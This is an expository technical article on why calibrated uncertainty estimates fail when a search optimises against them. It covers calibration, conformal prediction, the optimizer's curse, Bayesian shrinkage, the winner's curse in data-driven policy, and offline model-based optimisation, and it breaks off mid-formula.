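# Why Uncertainty Estimates Fail Under Optimisation

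## Calibration, uncertainty estimates and search

An uncertainty estimate is a number or range that a model gives for how wrong its prediction may be. For example, a weather service puts the chance of rain at 30%, a regression model predicts that a protein melts at 60 °C, give or take 4 °C, and an image classifier attaches a confidence of 0.97 to the label "fox squirrel". People usually check such estimates against outcomes on a set of cases before relying on them. Estimates that pass this check can still fail badly when a search procedure uses the same model to look for the best protein or the best answer, because the search picks cases unlike those in the check.

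### Calibration and coverage

A weather forecaster is well calibrated, in the sense Dawid used in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on. The same idea applies to intervals. If the forecaster gives a 75% interval each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, those intervals are well calibrated if three quarters of them contain the actual maximum. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage.

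For yes-or-no outcomes, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, put the definition formally. Let X be what the model has to go on, Y the outcome (1 or 0), p(X) the predicted probability, and D the distribution that the cases come from. The predictor p is perfectly calibrated under D if, for every value v that it ever gives,

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v.

The corresponding requirement for an interval or set C(X) is that P(Y ∈ C(X)) be at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate (0.1 for 90% coverage). The probability is again taken over cases from D.

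Calibration is useful because it makes decisions easy. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, so anyone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever it reached 10%. With a calibrated forecast, the same rule is still the best one available, even if the forecast is far from the truth on individual days. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be rainy. Two calibrated forecasters can also give 60% and 30% for the same day, since each of them groups the days differently.

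Both definitions are averages over D, so they can hide large errors in a small part of the data. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. If those patients make up 1% of the data and the predictor is off by 50 percentage points for each of them, they add at most half a point to the average calibration error. Coverage has the same weakness. Intervals with 90% coverage overall may always contain the true value for 90% of cases and never for the other 10%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no procedure can guarantee coverage separately for each input without assumptions about the distribution.

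The claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies a set of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes predictions as calibrated *on* a given set. Dawid had already pointed out that a forecaster can adjust the quoted probabilities until the overall record looks right, but they may still disagree with the frequencies on some other set of days, even one that an observer picked before knowing the weather. A search also picks cases before their outcomes are known, so probabilities that are calibrated overall may be wrong on the cases it picks.

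### Ignorance and noise

A forecast of 50% can reflect noise in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) or a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). If somebody has tossed a coin ten thousand times and found it fair, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and further tosses will not improve the forecast. If nobody has examined the coin and it may be biased either way, the forecast also reflects ignorance of the bias, most of which a few hundred tosses would remove. As *JUCAL* (2026) puts it, someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the odds were still 50/50.

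The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction only makes sense within a given model of the situation. Bickford Smith and colleagues are more critical in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They find that researchers use the two terms for several different quantities, and they show that the most popular formula for epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, sometimes very inaccurately. Estimates labelled "epistemic uncertainty" therefore need to be checked.

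Epistemic uncertainty matters most for a search because it is large where data are sparse, and anyone looking for something better than everything measured so far has to look there.

### Where uncertainty estimates come from

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a covariance function, which sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. In the worked example in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*, the correlation ρ falls with the distance d between two inputs as exp(−d²/2). One exact measurement multiplies the standard deviation at any point by √(1 − ρ²). That factor is zero at the measured point, about 0.8 one unit away, and practically 1 at three units, where the interval is almost as wide as it was before the measurement. A careful searcher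 would want intervals that widen away from the data, but here their width depends on the user's assumption about ρ and not on the measured value. If the covariance function is held fixed, a surprising measurement therefore narrows the intervals exactly as much as an expected one.

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting weights or on different samples of data. Its uncertainty estimate is ensemble disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions. This assumes that the members will agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data do not. If all the members make the same mistake, the spread does not show it.

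A classifier produces a confidence along with its prediction. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one over the possible labels. A language model likewise gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, and it can also state a confidence in words if asked. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats softmax outputs as a heuristic with no guarantee. There is still some reason to expect calibration, because developers usually train classifiers on a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model gives the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no smooth readjustment of its outputs would lower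 that loss by much. The paper offers this as an explanation of why the image classifiers and language models of the time were often well calibrated straight after training, when an earlier generation of image classifiers had not been. But the loss in the theorem is an average over a distribution, so the theorem implies calibration only over that distribution.

Conformal prediction takes any of these estimates, good or bad, and adds a coverage guarantee. In its simplest version, the analyst fits a model on one part of the data, then uses the rest as a calibration set, recording the absolute residual for each case, which is the distance between the prediction and the true value. Suppose the model predicts melting points and the nine calibration residuals are 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.0 degrees. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates,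 2024) gives the margin for coverage 1 − α as the residual at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, when the m residuals are sorted from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage that position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so every new prediction gets a margin of 4.0 degrees, and a predicted melting point of 60 degrees becomes the interval from 56 to 64.

The rule works because, if the new case's unknown residual arose in the same way as the nine known ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest and falling outside the margin. For 95% coverage the rule would need the tenth-smallest residual, but only nine are known, so nine cases are too few to give a finite interval at that level. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this argument to hold, though a poor model has large residuals and so produces wide intervals. For classification,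 Angelopoulos and Bates replace the residual with one minus the softmax output of the correct label, which gives a prediction set of every label whose score is within the margin.

The argument does require exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this means shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together must leave their joint distribution unchanged. If a search chose the new case because the model scored it highly, that case is no longer one of ten interchangeable draws, and the one-in-ten argument does not apply to it.

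### Search and its strength

Search means any procedure that picks options because a model scores them well. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) gives an example from protein design. A model scores every variant that differs from a starting protein at a single position, the best variant becomes the new starting protein, and the process repeats until the computing budget runs out. A simpler procedure, best of K, draws K candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one. Gradient ascent changes a candidate slightly in the direction that raises its score fastest. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour towards actions that earn higher scores, and Bayesian optimisation alternates between a model's proposals and real measurements.

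The score often comes from a surrogate model, a learned model that stands in for an expensive true measurement during the search. A proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of the value they want. For example, Fannjiang and Listgarten describe laboratory tests that rank enzymes by how well cells carrying them survive. Such a test can handle hundreds of thousands of variants, but factors unrelated to the enzyme also affect survival. A surrogate trained on proxy data has two possible sources of error, because it may predict the proxy inaccurately and the proxy may not match the value people want. The well-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

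Every search starts from a reference distribution, the distribution of options before the search acts, on which somebody trained or checked the model. The strength of a search is how far it moves away from there. For best of K the number K will do as a measure. A more general one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q is the reference distribution, P is the distribution of what the search returns, and the sum runs over all options x. The ratio inside the logarithm is the number of times likelier the search has made an option, and the divergence averages its logarithm over the options that the search returns. It is zero if the search changes nothing. For best of K, as long as no two candidates tie, it works out at log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 2.0 for K = 20 and 5.9 for K = 1,000 (in natural logarithms). Fifty times as many candidates bring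 less than three times the divergence.

### A model that is right nine times in ten

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 10 are excellent and 990 are ordinary. A model classifies all 10 excellent candidates and 890 of the ordinary ones correctly, but wrongly rates the other 100 as excellent.

| Candidates | Number | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
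| Rated ordinary | 890 | 890 | 100% |
| Rated excellent (what a search picks) | 110 | 10 | 9% |

Suppose the model also attaches a confidence of 90% to each of its verdicts. Across the pool, exactly 90% of the verdicts are correct. Among the candidates that a search would return, ten out of eleven verdicts are wrong, even though the model is the same, because the search selects high scores and nearly all the high scores are mistakes. The error rate also rises with the strength of the search. If the search picks the best of K candidates from this pool, breaking ties at random, the chance that the model has misjudged the chosen candidate is 10% for K = 1, 40% for K = 5 and 82% for K = 20, and it approaches 91% as K grows.

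A finer check would catch this model, since looking at the "excellent" ratings separately would show that only 10 of the 110 were good. If the score were a probability of excellence that met Gopalan and Hu's definition perfectly, picking the top scorers from the same pool would be harmless on average, because the definition already holds at each value of the score. Real models fall short of this where errors harm a search most. Top scores are rare, so a check has few cases there and they barely affect the overall average. A search that builds its own candidates also leaves the pool, and nobody has checked what a score of 0.9 means outside it. Nobody can check the model on the search's own candidates in advance, either. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because nobody knows the distribution of designed proteins until the model that guides the design exists.

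Search can make an uncertainty estimate fail in four ways. First, picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours options whose estimates are too high, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Second, a search for something new leaves the region where data limited the model's errors. Third, when an attacker or a training process targets the confidence score itself, the score can rise without the answers getting any better. Fourth, decisions based on a model affect the data that arrive next or the outcomes themselves. In feedback covariate shift, only the inputs change, because a model trained on the earlier data chose the new ones.

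## Why the best-looking option disappoints

The optimizer's curse requires only that the estimates are noisy and that the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest one. Even if the estimates are right on average for every option, the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Harrison and March had described it in 1984 as "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision yields and what the decision-maker expected. Auction theorists call a closely related effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

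### The proof

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The estimate comes from something cheaper, such as a $50,000 consulting project. Write μ(i) for the true value of option i and V(i) for its estimate, and suppose that the estimates are unbiased, so that the average of V(i) over all the errors that could have occurred is μ(i). Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

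V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. The expression on the right is zero on average because the true values alone determine which option is b, and b's estimate is unbiased. The expected overstatement at s therefore can't be negative. Apart from ties, it is positive whenever an option other than b has some chance of having the top estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this short version of the argument in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

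The proof does not assume that the errors are normal, independent or equal in size. The errors help to determine s but not b. An option with a favourable error is more likely to come out on top, so the errors at the top are more favourable than average.

### How large the overstatement is

The simplest case to calculate has K equally good options. Each has a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below v only if all K estimates are, so its distribution function is Φ(v)^K, where Φ is the distribution function of a single error. Because the true values are zero, the mean of the highest estimate is the expected overstatement.

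| Number of options K | Expected overstatement | Coverage of a 90% interval at the selected option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | practically 0% |

The last column is about the interval V(i) ± 1.645, which covers the true value of any particular option 90% of the time. It covers the true value of the selected option only if the highest of the K estimates lies between −1.645 and 1.645, which has probability 0.95^K − 0.05^K. Checking all the intervals against the true values would show 90% coverage for any K, but with 100 options, the interval for the selected option, which is the one that matters to the decision-maker, would almost never contain the true value.

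Equal true values are the worst case, since even a perfect analysis couldn't separate the options. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The overstatement falls as the gap Δ grows, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It falls more slowly than they first reported, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. At a gap of one standard deviation, the expected overstatement is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. At a gap of two standard deviations, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

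The curse is weaker when the options' estimates share the same errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, the estimates for different ways of developing an oil field may all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. They illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by an amount a. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the expected overstatement for the chosen option is a/2. If the errors always agree, it is zero. The decision-maker may still be wrong about the oil, but not in a predictable direction.

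### Shrinkage

Real options differ in value. Suppose the true values of 100 options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 as before. The estimates then have a variance of 2, so the highest averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. That option's true value averages only half as much, 1.77, because half of the variance in the estimates is noise. The 90% interval around its estimate contains the true value about 43% of the time.

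Choosing the highest estimate was still a good decision. A random pick would have had an expected value of zero, and even a perfect analysis would have achieved only 2.51. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise argues that the naive estimate of the decision's value is too optimistic, not that the optimizer is deciding badly.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes the true values before any estimates come in. If the prior has mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean

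E[μ(i) | V(i)] = m + (V(i) − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This pulls every estimate towards m, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage. In the example the multiplier is 1/2, so the top estimate of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is the right answer. The posterior standard deviation is √(1/2), and an interval extending 1.645 times that distance on either side of the posterior mean contains the selected option's true value exactly 90% of the time.

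This formula doesn't adjust for the number of options, and no adjustment is necessary. The posterior describes what the analyst should believe about the true values given all the estimates. Those estimates determine which option is selected, so an analyst who has already taken them into account learns nothing more from the fact that option 37 came out on top. Dawid discussed this in 1994 as a selection paradox, since it implies that a Bayesian may ignore how an option was picked, and Senn returned to it in 2008. Most of the apparent paradox arises because unbiased estimates and posterior means are right on average in different senses. An unbiased estimate is right on average over possible errors, with the true value held fixed, but selection favours some errors over others. A posterior mean is right on average over possible true values, with the estimates held fixed, so it remains right on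 average when selection is based on those estimates.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects their values but not their ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can change which option ranks first. Suppose option A has an estimate of 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2. Under the same prior as before, A's estimate shrinks to 1.6 and B's to 0.6, so A is the better choice despite its lower initial estimate.

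### What a wrong prior does

All of this assumes that the prior and the noise model are right. The table below repeats the example with 100 options for analysts who assume different spreads of true values. The correct spread is 1, and the expected true value of the selected option is 1.77 in every row.

| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Average estimate for the selected option | Coverage over all 100 options | Coverage at the selected option |
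|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 3.55 | 90% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.84 | 93% | 71% |
| 1 (correct) | 1.77 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 63% | 32% |

If an analyst assumes a spread of 2, the intervals contain the truth for 93% of all the options, so they would look slightly too wide in an ordinary check. But at the selected option they miss the truth 29% of the time, nearly three times as often as they should. An analyst who assumes too narrow a spread makes the opposite mistake and undervalues the best option by about 1.06, though a check over all the options would reveal a problem.

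A wrong noise model can do more damage. Suppose a data-entry error adds 10 points to one of the 100 estimates. That option will almost certainly win, and after shrinkage by half it still looks worth about 5, when on average it is worth nothing. The formula assumes that errors of 10 standard deviations don't happen, so it counts half of the error as merit. Averaged over all the options, the shrunken estimates are only 0.05 too high.

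### The dispute over priors

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith (2019), in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, disagrees. He had been an analyst for about two and a half years at GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, and had worked mainly on its cost-effectiveness models. He uses "wrong-way reduction" to mean replacing a messy problem with a tidy formula that creates more trouble than it removes. He accepts that Bayesian methods are correct in the abstract, but argues that when nobody understands the uncertainty well, any particular prior is very hard to defend, and the corrected estimate is no more trustworthy than the prior.

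Christian Smith's example is mass deworming in places where almost all infections are light. Light infections with these worms cause few easily measurable symptoms, so the case for treatment relies on extrapolating from a study in a very different place with far heavier infections. GiveWell's analysts apply many discounts when they extrapolate. Smith doubts that anybody can do this reliably, and he worries about what happens when an organisation then ranks programmes by the results. He prefers options that look promising under several different models.

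Readers of the essay replied that a prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend, and that hunches and critical thinking rest on unproven assumptions too. They also argued that the curse affects every method that ranks options and takes the top one. For example, a charity that wins because it looks good under eight models out of ten has probably been helped by luck. Christian Smith partly conceded this, writing later that informal thinking probably helps but doesn't remove the curse. One of these readers added that if all the options are equally uncertain, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the curse matters only when some options are better understood than others. Smith replied that poorly understood projects differ in how poorly understood they are, and that nobody knows by how much.

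The most technical objection came from a commenter who took his side. Smith and Winkler's theorem about posterior means holds for any prior, even an absurd one, because it takes the expectation within the analyst's own model, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimates will match later measurements. Suppose an analyst flips 1,000 coins ten times each, starting with a uniform prior on each coin's long-run frequency of heads. If a coin lands heads all ten times, its posterior mean is 11/12, or about 92%. If all the coins are fair, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does this, and the analyst will then select a coin with a true frequency of 50% and expect 92%. A critic answered that the example relies on a fact the analyst didn't have. The commenter replied that in practice analysts always lack some facts like this.

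If there are many comparable options and the analyst knows how noisy the estimates are, they can infer the prior from the estimates themselves. In the example with 100 options, the analyst would see a variance of about 2, subtract the noise variance of 1, and conclude that the true values have a variance of about 1. With 100 estimates, the typical error in this procedure puts the multiplier between 0.42 and 0.56. The correct value is 0.5, so this is far better than no shrinkage. A 2007 paper by Schuyler and Nieman, which one reader of the essay pointed to, was written for the petroleum industry and models the population that candidate projects come from. Muehlhauser's confidence is justified for an oil company with hundreds of past projects on file. Someone who compares deworming with research on a risk that has never materialised has no such population, so Christian Smith's objection holds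 there, although his own suggestions don't escape the curse either.

Ben-Haim has the same worry about where the prior comes from, and he proposes a method that doesn't need one. The decision-maker sets the lowest acceptable outcome, q, and chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its error scale, before the outcome fell below q. For a single option i, this robustness is (V(i) − q) divided by the error scale. With q = 1 and the noise standard deviations as error scales, option A from the earlier example scores 2 and option B scores 1, so A wins again. The method still needs the error scales, and B scores higher when q is above about 1.67. It also doesn't correct the estimate of the chosen option's value.

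### Using one model to choose and to evaluate

Many decisions consist of a large number of small choices, and Gelman's post explains why the errors in them don't average out. Suppose that a hospital chooses between two treatments for each of 1,000 groups of patients, that the two are equally good in every group, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. In each group, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 too high. Averaging over the groups removes only the random variation around 0.56, so the hospital gets a precise estimate, with a standard error of about 0.03, of a benefit that doesn't exist. Gelman had proposed two remedies in a 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu. One was a Bayesian model of all the groups together, and the other was the parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model, repeats the whole selection on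 them, and measures the resulting overstatement.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each case. Researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to find the policy with the best predicted outcome, and then report that prediction as the policy's benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers of this kind in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 53 evaluated the policy with a model instead of with outcomes, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model for choosing and evaluating. Twenty-five of the 53 defended evaluating with a model by citing the model's accuracy, and seven by citing its calibration. Nine gave confidence intervals for the benefit, but none of the intervals accounted for an optimizer having picked the policy.

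Bastani and colleagues then use two small examples to show that accuracy and calibration are not a sufficient defence. In the first, the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, then collapses to zero just before the maximum dose. For example, the outcome might climb from 0 to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then fall back to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to evenly spread doses, explains about 96% of the variation. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted outcome gives the maximum dose, where the prediction is 99.5 and the true outcome is 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data doesn't help, because with enough data the two lines are identical.

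The paper counts the straight line as well calibrated because it is so accurate overall. The line fails badly at the very top under Gopalan and Hu's stricter definition, which requires predictions to be right at each predicted value separately. The second example is harder to dismiss. Refugees go to location A or location B, and a refugee's outcome is bx at either location, where x is a personal characteristic with a standard normal distribution and b is a positive constant. In the past almost everyone went to B, so the data can't show whether x affects outcomes everywhere or only at B. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and the penalty is smallest when the effect is split equally between these two explanations. The model then correctly predicts bx at B but predicts bx/2 at A, where the outcome is also bx.

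This model is accurate and nearly calibrated at every predicted value, because hardly any past cases are at A. But it predicts that A halves the disadvantage of anyone with a negative x. A policy that sends those people to A has a predicted average gain of about 0.2b and a true gain of zero. A second model trained on separate data has the same penalty and makes the same split, so it predicts the same false gain. Even calibration at each predicted value therefore does not protect against this error if the decision changes which cases occur.

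For a more realistic test, Bastani and colleagues used published US statistics to simulate a refugee resettlement programme with 43 locations. They made each refugee's chance of employment depend on the person and on the location but not on the combination of the two, so no assignment that fills every location can raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 more. The method from an influential earlier paper on refugee matching gave an estimated gain of around 60% when its own model was used to evaluate the placements. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%.

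The simulation shows that a predicted gain of 60% is weak evidence of an actual gain, though Bastani and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the real programmes bring no benefit. A more trustworthy check counts only refugees whose actual location matches the proposed one, and weights each by the inverse of their probability of being assigned there. This check is unbiased if past assignments were random with known probabilities. With 43 locations, though, few refugees match, and in the simulation the results varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, enough to train a convincing model but too little to test its recommendations against outcomes.

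### Calibration at the selected option

A decision-maker who relies on the top estimate needs it to be right on average in the cases where it comes out on top. For each option i that the search might select,

E[V(i) − μ(i) | i is selected] = 0.

This is a special case of requiring predictions to be unbiased given the decisions they lead to. The examples above show that predictions can be calibrated on average without meeting that requirement. The corresponding requirement for intervals is that they cover the true value at the stated rate, given that the option was selected. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) construct intervals that meet this requirement, and offer a compromise for users who only need the coverage to hold on average over the options that might have won.

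A cruder approach is to make all the intervals hold at once. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) points out that a guarantee covering every option simultaneously limits the curse, because the selected option is one of them, whereas a separate guarantee for each option does not. For 100 independent estimates with normal errors, a simultaneous 90% guarantee needs a margin of about 3.28 standard deviations, about twice the usual 1.645. The paper's own method instead evaluates each decision under the worst distribution that is still reasonably close to the data, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result.

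Other corrections estimate the overstatement and subtract it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) does this for an analyst who chooses a decision to minimise average cost over n past observations. The average cost on those observations understates the decision's expected cost on new ones. The paper's formula removes the part of this bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it requires solving the problem only once. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the corrected estimate tracked the true performance of investment portfolios closely enough to find the best setting of a caution parameter. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and the analyst must know the cost function and how the decision depends on the data.

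Sample splitting needs less mathematics. The analyst chooses an option with one part of the data and estimates its value with the rest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post on Smith and Winkler's article, describes the version with two independent estimates for each option. Choosing with less data makes the choice worse on average. If the analyst in the example with 100 options splits the data in half, the estimates from each half have a noise variance of 2 instead of 1, and the expected true value of the selected option drops from 1.77 to 1.45. The second half then gives an unbiased estimate of the selected option's value. Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by repeating the procedure with different splits. With only a few splits, as Iyengar and colleagues note, it makes the decision look slightly worse than it is, because each round chooses with less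 data than the final decision will use.

The best correction depends on how far apart the options are. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that cross-fitting, a form of repeated sample splitting, performs best when the options are similar, and that resampling methods often have a low mean squared error when the differences are moderate. Splitting works only if the second part of the data provides actual measurements of the selected option. In the refugee examples, the second part merely trained another model, which had the same bias as the first.

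## Searching beyond the data the model was trained on

In most of the examples so far, the decision-maker had a list of options and an estimate for each. A search that generates its own options can reach inputs on which nobody has checked the model. The model's errors on those inputs may not average to zero, and more data like the training data may not reduce them.

Designers face this problem in offline model-based optimisation, where they must use a fixed set of measured designs to propose a better one, without further measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews such work on proteins, materials and neural network architectures. The typical failure, which the review calls "objective hacking", is that the search exploits the surrogate's errors in regions without data.

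### How gradient ascent leaves the data

The designer first fits a surrogate model f̂ by minimising its average squared error on the measured designs. The search then starts from a known design, often the best one measured, and repeats the step

x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇f̂(x(t)),

where ∇f̂ is the gradient of the predicted value and η sets the step size. After a fixed number of steps, the current x is the proposed design.

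At first the designs still resemble measured ones, and the predictions are fairly good. But the search started from one of the best designs in the data, so a design with a much higher predicted value usually has to differ from all the measured ones. Training penalised errors only at the measured designs, and Fu and Levine (2021) point out in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the fitting process has little control over predictions elsewhere. The search moves away from designs whose predicted values are too low and towards those whose predicted values are too high, with no new measurements to correct these errors.

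A search can easily leave the training data when designs have many parts. In one of Fu and Levine's test problems, a design is a fluorescent protein with 238 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each. There are more than 10³⁰⁹ such proteins, and the data contain 5,000 of them. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, consider it almost certain that a search will meet designs outside the data, so they train a second network to keep the search close to known designs.

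### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true value of a design x is 2x − x². This rises from 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1, then falls more and more steeply. A designer has measured the value exactly at 40 points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The best straight line through the measurements is about x + 1/6, and it explains 94% of the variation. To get an uncertainty estimate, the designer fits an ensemble of straight lines, each to a random resample of the 40 measurements. The slopes average about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

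This ensemble passes a calibration check within the range of the data. If the designer combines its spread with the line's typical misfit of 0.075, the 90% intervals contain the true value for about 92% of the inputs between 0 and 1. But the predicted gradient is about 1 everywhere, so gradient ascent keeps increasing the input without stopping.

| x | Ensemble prediction | Ensemble spread | True value | Overstatement |
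|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.08 | 0 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 0.13 | −3 | 6.17 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 0.23 | −15 | 20.17 |

At x = 5, the 90% interval runs from about 4.8 to 5.6, and the true value is −15. Outside the data, the spread grows only in proportion to the distance from the middle of the data, while the overstatement, x² − x + 1/6, grows with the square of that distance. The overstatement is about 29 times the spread at x = 2 and 90 times at x = 5, so no fixed multiple of the spread would correct for it. Even if we subtracted ten times the spread from every prediction, the score would still rise with x.

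The members agree because they are all straight lines fitted to resamples of the same 40 points. Resampling measures how much the best line would change if the points between 0 and 1 had been slightly different, but not whether a straight line is the wrong shape. More data of the same kind makes the members agree more closely without making them more accurate. With 4,000 measurements between 0 and 1, the spread at x = 5 would drop to about 0.02, but the overstatement would still be about 20.

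An ensemble of parabolas would do much better. Even if each of the 40 measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's prediction at x = 5 would typically be within about 4 of the true value, and its spread would also be about 4. So an ensemble can give sensible uncertainty far from the data if its family of models includes the true function, but in a real design problem nobody knows whether it does.

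### What a Gaussian process does instead

A Gaussian process can model the same curve without containing a parabola. Here the process has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and the covariance function from the first section, exp(−d²/2), and it is conditioned on exact measurements at x = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| x | Prediction | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
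| 2 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.96 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −15 |

Far from the data, both the prediction and the standard deviation return to their prior values. The highest prediction is at about x = 0.95, very close to the true optimum, and a search that follows the predictions stops there. The standard deviation at x = 5 is still far too small for an error of 15, but this does little harm because a search for high predictions would not lead there.

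A search for high uncertainty would go beyond the training data, though. Bayesian optimisation tries uncertain points because it can measure them and learn from the result. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the offline setting, where algorithms tend to avoid uncertain regions because they can't take more measurements.

The protection depends on the covariance function. If the analyst divides all distances by 10 before applying the formula, one measurement at x = 1 cuts the standard deviation at x = 5 to 38% of its prior value, whatever the true function does in between. If the analyst multiplies distances by 10, the uncertainty returns to its prior level halfway between neighbouring measurements, and the model has learned almost nothing. A covariance function based on the product of the two inputs is worse still for this curve, because it produces a distribution over straight lines, which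 leads to the same error as the ensemble. Fu and Levine used an inner-product covariance of this type for their protein problem. The best resulting design scored 2.89, lower than a protein already in the data, which scored 3.15.

Another obstacle is computing time, which for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. Kim and colleagues therefore consider Gaussian processes infeasible for large datasets. Researchers often use neural networks instead and estimate uncertainty with ensembles or with dropout, which involves switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much the predictions vary. According to the review, these estimates can be less reliable.

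### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks are flexible, so the members of an ensemble could in principle make different predictions outside the data. Fu and Levine tested this on a small set of points from a sine curve. They trained 32 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different resample of the points. Where there were no data, the networks still predicted similar values, and the ensemble was confident even where it was wrong. The evidence is a single plot of a one-dimensional problem, without a calibration score, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

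Their alternative is normalised maximum likelihood. To judge how plausible a value y is for a new design x, the method adds the invented measurement (x, y) to the data, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to y. After doing this for every possible y, it rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p(y | x) = q_y(y | x) / Σ q_y′(y′ | x),

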